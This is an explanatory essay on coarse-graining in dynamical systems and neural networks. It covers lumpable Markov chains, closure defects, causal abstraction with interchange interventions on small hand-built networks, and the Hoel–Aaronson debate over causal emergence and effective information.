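Rule 184 has a more useful coarse level. It is a simple model of traffic in which black cells are cars, and each car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an exact automaton with three states, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and traffic jams.

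The success rate of 240 out of 256 probably doesn't carry over to other kinds of systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost all cellular automata can be coarse-grained if the blocks are large enough, but their evidence is numerical, and many of these coarse-grainings would be as trivial as the one for rule 110. They also think coarse-graining works so often on automata because one short rule generates everything that happens. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules to two states. Such blocks have four possible states, but when they tried random four-state automata, only about one in 16 million could be coarse-grained. A trained network's billions of weights aren't random, but no short rule generates them.

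### When merging states is exact

The same condition applies to systems that involve chance. A *Markov chain* moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose we sort the states into groups and want to describe the chain by its current group alone. This works exactly if, for any two states x and x′ in the same group and for every group H,

P(next state is in H | x) = P(next state is in H | x′)

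Mathematicians call such a chain *lumpable*. In a deterministic system, the probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the condition is that all states in a group must lead to the same next group.

If a Markov chain has three states, merging states 1 and 2 into a group called A gives an exact chain when the system is equally likely to move to state 3 from either one. For example, if that probability is 0.2 for both, a system in A moves to state 3 with probability 0.2, whichever of the two states it is in.

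Now suppose that state 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.3 instead. If w is the probability that a system in A is in state 1, its chance of moving to state 3 is

0.2w + 0.3(1 − w)

which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. A merged model with a rate of 0.2 is wrong by 0.1 whenever the system is in state 2. With a rate of 0.25, it is wrong by 0.05 in both states. The instruction "put the system in A" is also ambiguous, because there are two ways to carry it out and they have different effects.

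The hidden detail can also make the merged system seem to have a memory. Suppose the system starts in state 1 or 2 with equal probability, never switches between them, and never returns from state 3. The rate of leaving A is 0.25 at first. But systems in state 2 tend to leave sooner, so those that remain after ten steps are mostly in state 1, and the rate has fallen to about 0.22. A merged model with a constant rate of 0.25 predicts that 5.6 percent of systems will still be in A after ten steps, but the true figure is 6.8 percent. An observer who can see only A and state 3 could predict better by tracking how long the system has been in A.

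### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a self-contained coarse level to software. When a program computes a + b, the result depends on a and b, not on what individual electrons in the chip do. The paper defines three ways a coarse level can be closed off from the detail below it.

*Informational closure* is about prediction. A level has it when someone who knows the coarse history can't predict the coarse future any better by also learning the detailed history:

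I(detailed past; coarse future | coarse past) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another.

A coarse level is *causally closed* when every difference between detailed histories that affects the coarse future is visible at the coarse level. More precisely, suppose we group detailed histories that give the same probabilities for the coarse future, then group coarse histories in the same way. The level is causally closed when the two sets of groups match one to one.

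*Computational closure* compares the simplest machines that could generate the detailed and coarse processes. Each state of such a machine is a group of histories that lead to the same forecast for that machine's process. The coarse level is computationally closed if merging states of the detailed machine gives the coarse one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together, and that either one implies computational closure when the coarse state depends only on the current detailed state. Computational closure doesn't imply the other two, and they show this with a four-state Markov chain. From states 1 and 3, the chain moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4, it moves to state 3 or 4 with equal probability. Suppose we merge states 1 and 2 into A, and states 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start,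 the sequence of As and Bs looks exactly like fair coin tosses. The simplest machine for coin tosses has a single state, which we can get by merging all four states, so this level is computationally closed. But it isn't informationally or causally closed, because someone who knows the detailed state can predict the next letter with certainty: states 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B.

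A researcher who saw only the letters would find a perfectly regular statistical law and might not realize it was incomplete. Moving the system from state 1 to state 2 without changing the current letter would flip the next letter every time. Rosas and colleagues warn that their definition of causal closure, which uses the system's ordinary probabilities, guarantees the effects of interventions only if we observe the system fully. Researchers can observe a neural network fully, but data from ordinary inputs covers only the states those inputs produce, and an intervention can create others.

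One of their examples is a *Hopfield network*, a simple model of memory. Each of its n neurons is on (+1) or off (−1), and the chance that neuron j is on at the next step depends on a weighted sum of the current states:

hⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼXᵢ

To store m patterns, the designer sets each weight to

wᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ pᵢᵏpⱼᵏ

where pᵢᵏ is the value of neuron i in pattern k. Substituting this into the sum gives

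hⱼ = Σₖ pⱼᵏZᵏ, with Zᵏ = (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢᵏXᵢ

Each Zᵏ measures how closely the network's current state resembles pattern k. The neurons' next states depend on their current states only through these m similarities, so the similarities form a causally closed level.

A Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons and five stored patterns has a million weights, but five numbers, the similarities between its current state and each pattern, are enough to predict how those similarities will change. Unlike gas molecules, the neurons are not interchangeable, since each has its own value in each pattern. The coarse level is exact because the five patterns determine all million weights. Training doesn't guarantee an exact coarse level, and Rosas and colleagues note that lumpability is uncommon.

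### Layers in place of time steps

In all these examples, the same rule applies at every step. A forward pass is different, because each layer has its own weights and runs only once. We can still ask for closure if we treat layers as time steps. Let h be all the activations at one layer, for every token in the text. If F is the function that produces the next layer's activations, closure requires that

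q′(F(h)) = G(q(h))

where q and q′ are the coarse-grainings before and after the layer, and G is the coarse rule. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, state the closure condition in this general form, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. Causal abstraction requires a similar agreement when someone intervenes on the coarse variables.

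Closure is easier to achieve across layers in some ways. The coarse variables can differ from layer to layer, so a model of subject–verb agreement might track whether the subject is plural in an early layer and whether the next word is "are" in a later one. The irreducibility argument is also weaker here, because it concerns predicting a system many steps ahead and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. It matters more when a language model writes a long text, which takes many forward passes.

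Closure is harder in other ways. Every layer may need its own coarse rule, so the description can grow with the depth of the network. Rosas and colleagues also assume in their proofs that a system's statistics stay the same over time. Activation statistics usually differ between layers, so their theorems don't automatically apply.

Closure can also be trivial. Suppose we label each layer's activations with the final answer they lead to. The label never changes from one layer to the next, so the coarse rule "keep the label" is exact for every deterministic network. But working out the label at an early layer requires running the rest of the network, so all the complexity has moved from the coarse rule into the alignment map. A claim of closure is therefore informative only if that map is reasonably simple.

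### Grading a closure defect

Few coarse levels of a real network are likely to be exactly closed, so it helps to have a measure of how far they fall short. Liu and Zhang define the *closure defect* as the largest gap between the two routes:

ε = max over x in S of d(q′(F(x)), G(q(x)))

Here S is the set of detailed states we care about, and d measures the distance between coarse states. The level is approximately closed if ε is no larger than a tolerance chosen in advance.

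In the three-state chain, with distance measured as the difference in probability, a merged model with a rate of 0.2 has a defect of 0.1. Changing the rate to 0.25 reduces the defect to 0.05, the lowest value any rate can give. So half of the original defect came from a poor choice of rate. The rest comes from merging states that behave differently, and we could remove it only by separating states 1 and 2 again.

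The defect depends on which states are in S. It may be small for the activations that ordinary text produces and much larger for those that an intervention could create. Since it measures only the worst case, a single unusual state can determine its value. A small defect also doesn't make a model useful. If we merge all the states into one, the defect is zero, because the coarse state never changes. Liu and Zhang therefore use the defect only to check accuracy and require a separate reason for preferring the coarse description.

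Small errors can also build up over many steps. In a Markov chain, they add up at worst, so a defect of 0.05 per step leads to an error of at most 0.5 after ten steps, and usually much less. But a layer of a neural network can amplify differences between its inputs. If each of 30 layers doubled an initial error of one millionth, the final error would exceed 1,000. Researchers who find a small defect at every layer therefore still have to check the high-level model's predictions for the network's final output.

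## When is a high-level causal model exactly true of a network?

A closed coarse level predicts its own future as long as nobody interferes with the system. A high-level causal model must also predict what happens when someone sets one of its variables. The model is a *causal abstraction* of the network when all of these predictions are correct. There are several definitions of causal abstraction, which differ mainly in which interventions they count.

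### The commuting condition

Two maps connect a network with a high-level model. The *state map*, τ, computes the values of the high-level variables from the network's activations. The *intervention map*, ω, converts an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the high-level model. An alignment map defines both. If it assigns an activation to a variable S, then τ computes S from that activation, and ω maps overwriting the activation to setting S.

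Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, and Lᵢ for the network under an intervention i. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues give in *Causal Abstraction*, H is exactly true of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Run stands for the values that all the variables end up with. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and then coarse-grain the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and apply it to the small model. When the two routes always agree, mathematicians say that they *commute*. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked cellular automata in the same way, but without the interventions. Giving the network an input also counts as an intervention, because it sets the input variables, so the condition includes ordinary behaviour as a special case.

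### A network that adds three digits

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with a network that adds three digits from 0 to 9. A slight variant of their network has three activations in its middle layer:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b, h₃ = c

The network's output is h₁ + h₃. The proposed high-level model computes S = a + b and then Y = S + c. The alignment map assigns h₁ to S, treats h₃ as the network's copy of c, and leaves out h₂.

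To test this, we can use an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, the *base*, but replace some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the *source*. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing h₁ gives:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | −1 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | −1 | 6 | 15 |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 9 | −1 | 3 | 12 |

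In the algorithm, the same intervention changes S from 3 to 9, so Y = 9 + 3 = 12. The two models agree.

The network and the algorithm agree for every other pair of inputs too. Call the base (a, b, c) and the source (a′, b′, c′). After the swap, h₁ is a′ + b′ and h₃ is still c, so the network returns a′ + b′ + c. The algorithm returns the same sum, because S is a′ + b′ and c is unchanged. This holds whatever the digits are, so it covers all million pairs of base and source. Swapping h₃ gives a + b + c′ in both models, and swapping h₂ changes nothing. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that turn out as the high-level model predicts, is therefore 100 percent.

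The algorithm is a small but real simplification. Together, h₁ and h₂ distinguish all 100 combinations of a and b, while S has only 19 possible values.

A different algorithm could add b and c first and then a. It gives the same answer on every ordinary input, but no group of activations in this network can serve as the variable b + c. The digit b appears only in h₁ and h₂, which both also contain a, so we can't swap b without affecting a.

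### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the commuting condition in 2017 for causal models that involve chance, and called it *exact transformation*. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, explain it with an election. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements, and 99 people then vote. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the winner and the vote totals of three groups of 33 people. If all the members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities, the coarse model can give the right probabilities for every choice of advertisements. It can't represent forcing one particular person to vote yes, because no intervention on a group's total corresponds to that.

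Beckers and Halpern show that this definition is too permissive, because it lets us choose the state map, the intervention map and the permitted interventions separately. Suppose two models each have the variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁. In the second, the two variables are unrelated. If we permit only interventions on X₁ in the first model, and only interventions that set both variables to the same value in the second, we can pair these interventions so that their results always match. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

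Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving the intervention map from the state map. A low-level intervention matches a high-level one only if the state map takes the low-level states compatible with the first to exactly the high-level states compatible with the second. Every high-level state must also correspond to at least one low-level state. They call the resulting relation *abstraction*, and *strong abstraction* if every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart.

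*Constructive abstraction* also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. Some low-level variables may belong to no group. The summing network meets this requirement, with h₁ and h₃ as groups of one and h₂ left over.

Beckers and Halpern give an example that doesn't fit. An object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy, but both energies depend on the mass, so the groups of variables that determine them overlap. Setting the mass alone changes both energies but doesn't correspond to setting either one to a particular value. The two energies are still an abstraction in the weaker sense if we always set velocity, height and mass together.

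### States with the same value need the same effects

A bad choice of coarse variables can rule out every high-level model, whatever functions we give it. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) shows this with a simplified model in which two forms of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, are each either high (1) or low (0). The chance of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 otherwise.

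Suppose a scientist replaces the two variables with total cholesterol, LDL + HDL. A total of 1 could mean high LDL, with a risk of 0.9, or high HDL, with a risk of 0.1, so no function of the total can give the right risk in both cases. The difference, LDL − HDL, determines the risk exactly in this model, because the only states it merges are "both high" and "both low", and the risk is 0.1 in each.

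Xia and Bareinboim call the general requirement the *abstract invariance condition*. For any two detailed states v₁ and v₂,

if τ(v₁) = τ(v₂), then τ(F(v₁)) = τ(F(v₂))

where F stands for the system's own functions, which compute each variable from its causes. In other words, detailed states with the same coarse value must have the same coarse effects. If the system involves chance, this must hold for every setting of the background factors. Lumpable Markov chains meet a similar requirement.

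Xia and Bareinboim prove that a fully consistent high-level model exists if and only if the detailed model, or one that is causally equivalent to it, meets the condition. They also show how to build the high-level model. To find what a combination of coarse values leads to, they take any detailed state that has those values, apply the system's own functions, and coarse-grain the result. The condition guarantees that every such state gives the same coarse result.

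The yes-or-no model of the network that returns the larger of two numbers fails this condition because two activations that both count as "yes" can lead to different outputs.

Meeting the condition guarantees that some model over the chosen variables is right, but other models over the same variables can still be wrong. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, 85 percent of the patients who take both doses of a drug recover. In one high-level model, the drug causes these recoveries, and the model matches every frequency in the data. But wealthier patients are more likely to take both doses, and they are the only ones the drug helps. If doctors gave both doses to everybody, only half would recover. A correct model with the same two variables, treatment and recovery, exists, but nobody could identify it from their frequencies alone. Researchers who study neural networks can avoid this problem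 because they can intervene on the networks.

### Activations with no role

In the summing network, we can set h₂ to any number without affecting the output. The algorithm is exactly true partly because of this, and would no longer be if the output included even a small multiple of h₂.

The spare activation in Geiger, Lu and colleagues' original network is a second copy of a + b that doesn't affect the output. Using a *probe*, a small model trained to read information from activations, researchers would find the sum there as easily as in the first copy. Only an intervention reveals that the network uses just the first copy, so Geiger, Lu and colleagues don't accept successful probing as evidence of a causal role.

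The definitions differ on whether overwriting an unmapped activation may change the high-level variables. For Beckers and Halpern, setting an unmapped variable corresponds to doing nothing in the high-level model, so it must leave every high-level variable unchanged. Geiger and colleagues exclude such interventions from the test. The difference matters for activations that lie between two mapped ones. Suppose the summing network copied h₁ and h₃ in an extra layer before adding them. Geiger and colleagues' definition lets us leave the copies unmapped because they only pass on what they receive. But overwriting a copy would change the output, so the same high-level model would fail under Beckers and Halpern's definition.

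The looser definition is more practical for networks with dozens of layers because it doesn't require a high-level variable for every relay. But researchers need the stricter definition if they want to know whether anything outside the high-level model could change the output.

### Networks built to have an exact model

Some networks meet the condition because people designed them to. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set the weights of a small network by hand to solve a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results.

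In the network, each object is a 0 or a 1. The first layer has two activations for each pair, and the first pair's are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if the objects match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. Let d be the sum of these two activations and e the corresponding sum for the second pair. After correcting a sign in the published weights, the output is

ReLU(|d − e| − 0.99d − 0.99e)

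The network's output is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so 0 means "yes". The algorithm is exactly true of the network if we assign each pair of first-layer activations to the result of one comparison.

Engineers can also produce such networks automatically with Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023. Tracr turns short programs into transformer weights. Each variable in the program gets its own place in the lists of numbers that the transformer updates, so whoever compiles the program knows the alignment map before running the network. The program is true of the transformer apart from small numerical errors, which arise partly because attention can only approximate the program's all-or-nothing choices. Researchers can use compiled transformers to check whether their tools recover a known structure.

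A high-level model can be exact even when the weights have no obvious pattern. Beckers and Halpern describe an example from Rubenstein and colleagues that amounts to a single layer without ReLU. If every input's outgoing weights have the same sum, the average of the outputs depends only on the average of the inputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this condition imposes only 4,095 equations on 16.8 million weights, so the weights could look almost completely random and the law for the averages would still be exact.

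Nothing in training forces a network to satisfy equations like these, and changing a single weight by one thousandth is enough to break the law for the averages. Networks with identical outputs can also differ internally. A network with a single middle activation, h = a + b + c, adds three digits perfectly, but nothing in its middle layer represents a + b. A training loss that depends only on the answers is the same for this network as for the one with h₁, h₂ and h₃.

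### Variables spread over many neurons

Trained networks have another feature that constructive abstraction can't accommodate directly. Their variables are usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several variables, so the groups overlap. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that returns 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its two neurons hold a copy of the inputs that has been rotated by 20 degrees:

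n₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, n₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is 1 if 1.28n₁ + 0.60n₂ equals 2 (apart from rounding), which happens only when both inputs are 1.

Suppose we assign n₁ to x₁ and n₂ to x₂, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. Replacing x₁ with its source value makes both inputs 1, so the high-level model predicts an output of 1. But when we swap n₁ in the network, both neurons end up at 0.94, the weighted sum is 1.77 instead of 2, and the network returns 0. This happens because the swap brings over some of the source's x₂ and leaves some of the base's x₁ behind.

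We can solve this by rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating them forward again. The network now returns 1, as predicted. Geiger and colleagues call this a *distributed interchange intervention*. The rotation loses no information, so the rotated network is the same causal system in different coordinates, and we can look for a constructive abstraction of it.

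There is no particular reason for training to favor the original coordinates, because the next layer takes weighted sums of the neurons and can undo a rotation with different weights.

The effect of this kind of intervention on each neuron depends on the neuron's existing value, so it no longer replaces an activation with a constant. Geiger and colleagues compare it to editing one digit of a number. Changing the tens digit to 9 turns 347 into 397 and 512 into 592. As with ordinary interventions, edits to different digits can be made in any order, and a second edit to the same digit overrides the first. Geiger and colleagues prove that any set of operations that follows these two rules is equivalent to ordinary interventions on a suitable set of variables.

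Researchers have also trained a network to solve the puzzle with two pairs. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the researchers couldn't match the algorithm to groups of neurons in this network, but rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal it. They used a search procedure to learn the rotation because they couldn't find it by inspecting the weights.

Allowing rotations also makes more high-level models true. In the summing network, (h₁ + h₂)/2 equals a, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 + h₃ equals b + c. These two directions are at right angles, and the two values add up to the output. So after a suitable rotation and rescaling, we can swap b + c without changing a, and the algorithm that adds b and c first becomes exactly true as well. Whether an algorithm is true of a network therefore depends on which changes of coordinates we allow.

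### What swapping activations leaves untested

Interchange interventions only set activations to values that the network produces on some input, though different groups of activations can take their values from different inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines *interchange abstraction*, which requires the high-level model and the network to agree on all interchange interventions, and shows that it is the same as constructive abstraction limited to these values.

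The hand-built network for the puzzle shows how much this can matter. On real inputs, the two activations for the first pair are (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). A natural rule is to read the objects as matching if the activations are equal. Suppose we set them to (3, 3) while the second pair matches. By this rule, both pairs match, so the answer should be "yes". But d is 6 and e is 0, so the output is 6 − 5.94 = 0.06, which means "no". No interchange intervention would reveal the error, because no input produces (3, 3).

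Geiger and colleagues deal with such cases by leaving the alignment map undefined for values that no input produces. The algorithm is then exactly true, but over a smaller set of interventions. This is reasonable for explaining how the network handles real inputs, but less reassuring for controlling it by strengthening a pattern of activity, as in representation engineering. Strengthening a pattern can easily push activations to values that no input would produce.

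Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter relation, *mechanism-level* abstraction. Ordinary constructive abstraction is judged by the results of interventions on the model as a whole. The stricter version also requires each function in the high-level model to match its own piece of the network. They prove which groupings of the low-level variables allow this, but leave open how often typical examples of abstraction would meet the stricter requirement.

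### Does the network implement the algorithm?

Philosophers have long debated when a physical system implements a computation rather than merely behaving as if it did. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a permitted change of coordinates. They leave open which changes to permit, although this choice affects which algorithms a system counts as implementing.

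A simple case, modelled on one of theirs, is a third network that adds digits. It computes two middle activations directly from the inputs, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a + b + c. The output copies h₂, and h₁ has no effect on it. The algorithm that computes S = a + b first and then adds c is true of this network if we allow any reversible linear change of coordinates, but not if we allow only rotations. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the algorithm predicts 12, but swapping h₁ alone leaves the output at 6. If we instead choose the coordinates S = h₁ and W = h₂ − h₁, then W always equals c and the output is always S + W. To set S to 9 while keeping W at 3, we write 9 into h₁ and 12 into h₂, and the network returns 12. The same method works for every pair of inputs.

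Many people would deny that this network implements the algorithm, since it never uses the a + b in h₁, and we had to write the answer into h₂ ourselves. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept cases like this one. The algorithm correctly predicts what would happen under any change to its variables, and we can use it to control the network. They regard this as a minimal notion of implementation, and they accept that many true claims of this kind will explain very little. If any change of coordinates were allowed, almost any algorithm would fit almost any network that gives the right answers.

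In their view, such claims can lack a connection to *generalisation*, meaning how the system behaves in untested situations. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too, which requires processing the arrows using the same internal variables. In the network where h₁ doesn't affect the output, h₁ and h₂ compute a + b separately. If the digits arrived in an unfamiliar format, h₁ might get the sum right while h₂ got it wrong, so knowing S wouldn't help us predict the output. In the first summing network, any mistake in h₁ would carry through to the answer.

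There is some evidence that simpler alignment maps are better guides to new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear changes of coordinates to locate causal variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would succeed on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the price is in Turkish lira. But linear maps won't always be enough, since some small recurrent networks store sequences in a way that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction on alignment maps to vary between kinds of systems and tasks.

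Part of this problem is easier to handle if researchers state which inputs each claim of faithfulness covers. A claim that covers digits in unfamiliar formats is stronger than one that covers only the original format, and researchers can test it by running the same swaps on the new inputs. This doesn't help with inputs nobody has thought of, or with how the network will change after further training. For those, researchers need to know why the network came to use the variables it does, which the commuting condition doesn't explain.

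## Do coarse descriptions have more causal power than the parts?

A high-level model can make all the right predictions and still seem to describe something that does no work. Philosophers call this worry the *exclusion argument* and associate it mainly with Jaegwon Kim. Consider a network that writes "are" because the subject of a sentence is plural, and whose activations realise a high-level variable for "plural". The argument runs:

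1. The activations at one layer fix the activations at the next, and so the choice of "are".
2. The same activations also fix the value of "plural".
3. So the activations are already enough to bring about anything we might credit to "plural".
4. Unless effects routinely have two complete causes, "plural" does nothing.

By the same reasoning, the temperature of a room never switches on a heater, because the molecules do. The argument then applies to the molecules and to whatever they are made of, so only the lowest level of physics would have causal power.

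This doesn't make any high-level model false. A model that correctly predicts the effects of interventions will still do so whatever we call its variables, and many scientists are satisfied with that. Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), gives the example of scratching an itchy nose. He sees no conflict between saying that physics governs every particle in the nose and saying that the itch caused the scratching.

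In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Albantakis and Tononi, proposed that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than a detailed one. They called this *causal emergence*. If they are right, the exclusion argument fails in those cases, because the detailed description would leave out some of the causation.

### Effective information

The claim depends on how we measure causal power. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses *effective information* (EI). To calculate it, we set a system to each of its n possible states equally often, let it run for one step, and work out how much the state we chose tells us about the state that follows:

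EI = I(chosen state; next state)

Here I is mutual information, in bits. Hoel illustrates EI with systems of four states. If each state leads to a different next state, the choice of starting state determines the next one, and EI is 2 bits, the maximum for four states. If every state leads to all four with equal probability, the choice makes no difference, and EI is zero. EI would also be zero if every state led to the same one.

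So a system can fall short of the maximum in two ways, and EI separates them:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

*Determinism* is 1 when each state has only one possible successor and 0 when the next state is completely random. *Degeneracy* is 0 when all the states are equally common as effects and 1 when everything leads to the same state. In symbols,

determinism = 1 − H(next | chosen) / log₂ n

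degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

where H is *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(next) is our uncertainty about the next state before we know which state was chosen, and H(next | chosen) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know.

The last factor, log₂ n, is larger for systems with more states. A light switch that perfectly controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that perfectly controls a bulb's 256 brightness levels has an EI of 8 bits. A coarse description has fewer states, so this factor is always smaller for it. Its EI can still be higher if grouping the states reduces noise or degeneracy enough to compensate.

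### Aaronson's eight states

Aaronson explains causal emergence with a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If we choose among the eight at random, the system ends up in state 1 seven times out of eight, so

EI = ⅞ log₂(8/7) + ⅛ log₂ 8 ≈ 0.54 bits

We can group states 1 to 7 into A and call state 8 B. Each always leads to itself. If we choose A and B equally often, EI is 1 bit. Grouping the states reduces the size factor from 3 to 1, but it also reduces degeneracy from 0.82 to zero.

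Hoel's own example is a noisier version of this system, in which states 1 to 7 each lead to any of those seven with equal probability. Its detailed level has no degeneracy, but its determinism is only 0.18. The coarse level and the gain are the same as before.

Aaronson objects that the gain is a "normalization issue". Choosing each of the eight detailed states equally often means choosing A seven times out of eight, but the coarse calculation uses A only half the time, so the two numbers come from different experiments. The table shows the results when the experiments match.

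| Level | How often we choose each state | Information about the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | ⅛ each | 0.54 bits |
| Coarse | A ½, B ½ | 1 bit |
| Coarse | A ⅞, B ⅛ | 0.54 bits |
| Detailed | 1/14 each for states 1 to 7, ½ for state 8 | 1 bit |

With weights of ⅞ and ⅛, the coarse level gives 0.54 bits, the same as the detailed level gave. If we choose state 8 half the time, the detailed level also gives a full bit. Anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one, so in any single experiment the detailed description is at least as informative as the coarse one. This is the *data processing inequality*.

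### Hoel's reply

Hoel had anticipated some of this in the 2016 paper, which compares a system to a noisy communication channel. The state the sender chooses is the message, and the system's next state is what arrives. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that how much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each signal. The *channel capacity* is the most that can get through under any choice of these frequencies.

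In one of Hoel's examples, a channel with four signals scrambles the first three among themselves and always delivers the fourth correctly. A sender who uses all four equally often tries to send 2 bits per use, but only 0.81 bits get through on average. A sender who treats the first three as a single signal sends 1 bit per use without errors, so a 12-bit message takes 12 uses instead of 6. Hoel sees a coarse description as a code of this kind, which corrects errors in a system's causal relationships.

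This is a good account of why coarse variables are useful for controlling things, but it has a problem as an answer to the exclusion argument. The channel capacity is a property of the detailed system, and Hoel acknowledges that no coarse description can exceed it. The last row of the table shows that the full bit was available at the detailed level to anyone who chose the right interventions, which the coarse description identifies.

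Hoel also defends using a separate uniform distribution at each level. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) argue that we test whether a light switch controls a bulb by comparing "up" with "down", without weighting each position by the number of atomic arrangements that realise it. They compare this to running a randomised trial at each scale. They are surely right about how to test a switch, but Aaronson objected to comparing the resulting number with one from a different trial, and the light switch example doesn't address that. Hoel wrote a five-page response to the blog post, and Aaronson stood by the objection.

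### Sufficiency and necessity

Hoel later tried to make causal emergence independent of this dispute. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) examined a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. They tested the measures on a 16-state system that alternates between two groups of eight states, and varied its noise and degeneracy. Every measure was higher for the two groups than for the 16 states under at least some conditions.

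They also tried three ways of choosing the interventions: all states equally often, only states similar to the current one, and each state as often as it occurs naturally. They concede that overall EI shows no emergence with the third, as Aaronson's argument predicts, and conclude that EI is a conservative measure.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, rebuilds the theory on two quantities that most of these measures share. The *sufficiency* of a cause c for an effect e is the probability of e given c. Its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of e when some other cause occurs instead. Hoel averages both over all the system's transitions and defines the causal strength of a level as

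sufficiency + necessity − 1

A second version replaces sufficiency with determinism, and necessity with 1 minus degeneracy. This gives determinism minus degeneracy, which is EI without the size factor.

The original theory kept only the level with the highest EI. In Causal Emergence 2.0, the detailed level keeps its causal strength, and each coarser level is credited only with what it adds. In one chain of eight states, four states had identical effects. Causal strength was 0.66 at the detailed level and rose to 1 as Hoel merged those four. Merging further states added nothing.

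Jansma and Hoel extended the method to every possible way of grouping a system's states. Most groupings are useless. In a five-state system, only 5 of the 52 possible descriptions contributed anything. In a six-state example, the detailed level had a strength of 0.63, while two groupings that reduced it to the same number of states had strengths of 0.13 and 0.84.

### Does the new theory escape the objection?

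Hoel reports that emergence now appears even when the coarse distribution is derived directly from the detailed one, the condition Aaronson demanded. We can check this on Aaronson's eight-state example by giving the two coarse states probabilities of ⅞ and ⅛.

The version with determinism and degeneracy scores the detailed level at 0.18 and the coarse level at 0.54. Both levels carry the same 0.54 bits, as the table shows, but the formula divides those bits by log₂ 8 = 3 at the detailed level and by log₂ 2 = 1 at the coarse level. The coarse level scores higher because a smaller description can carry less information at most, so the same bits are a larger share of its maximum. Aaronson could reasonably call this another normalisation issue.

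The version with sufficiency and necessity does better. Every state has just one successor, so sufficiency is 1 at both levels. Necessity differs. If the system starts in state 3, it goes to state 1, but if we had started it in one of the other seven states at random, it would have gone to state 1 six times out of seven anyway. The necessity of state 3 is therefore only 1/7. State 8 is fully necessary for its effect, and the average over all eight states is

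⅞ × 1/7 + ⅛ × 1 = 0.25

At the coarse level, A is fully necessary for A and B is fully necessary for B, so the average causal strength rises from 0.25 to 1. Changing how often we choose A and B makes no difference.

This gain reflects the fact that it doesn't matter which of the first seven states the system starts in. For the same reason, Hoel thinks a room's temperature is a better causal explanation of a thermostat's reading than the arrangement of the room's molecules.

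It is less clear that the coarse level has causal power that the detailed level lacks. The detailed description of Aaronson's system already includes the fact that states 1 to 7 have the same effect. In Hoel's noisy version, some of the gain also comes from describing the effect less precisely, which raises sufficiency. State 1 has only a 1/7 chance of leading to state 2, but it is certain to lead to some state in A, just as A is. The detailed cause is therefore fully sufficient for the coarse effect.

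In a 2021 paper, Joe Dewhurst asked whether causal emergence based on EI is "neither causal nor emergent". As Comolatti and Hoel summarise the criticism, EI may capture only explanatory causation, not real causation. On this reading, the emergence is *epistemic*, meaning that it concerns which description is most useful for understanding or controlling the system and adds nothing to what the system does. Aaronson's example seems to favour this reading, since every fact about A and B follows from facts about the eight states.

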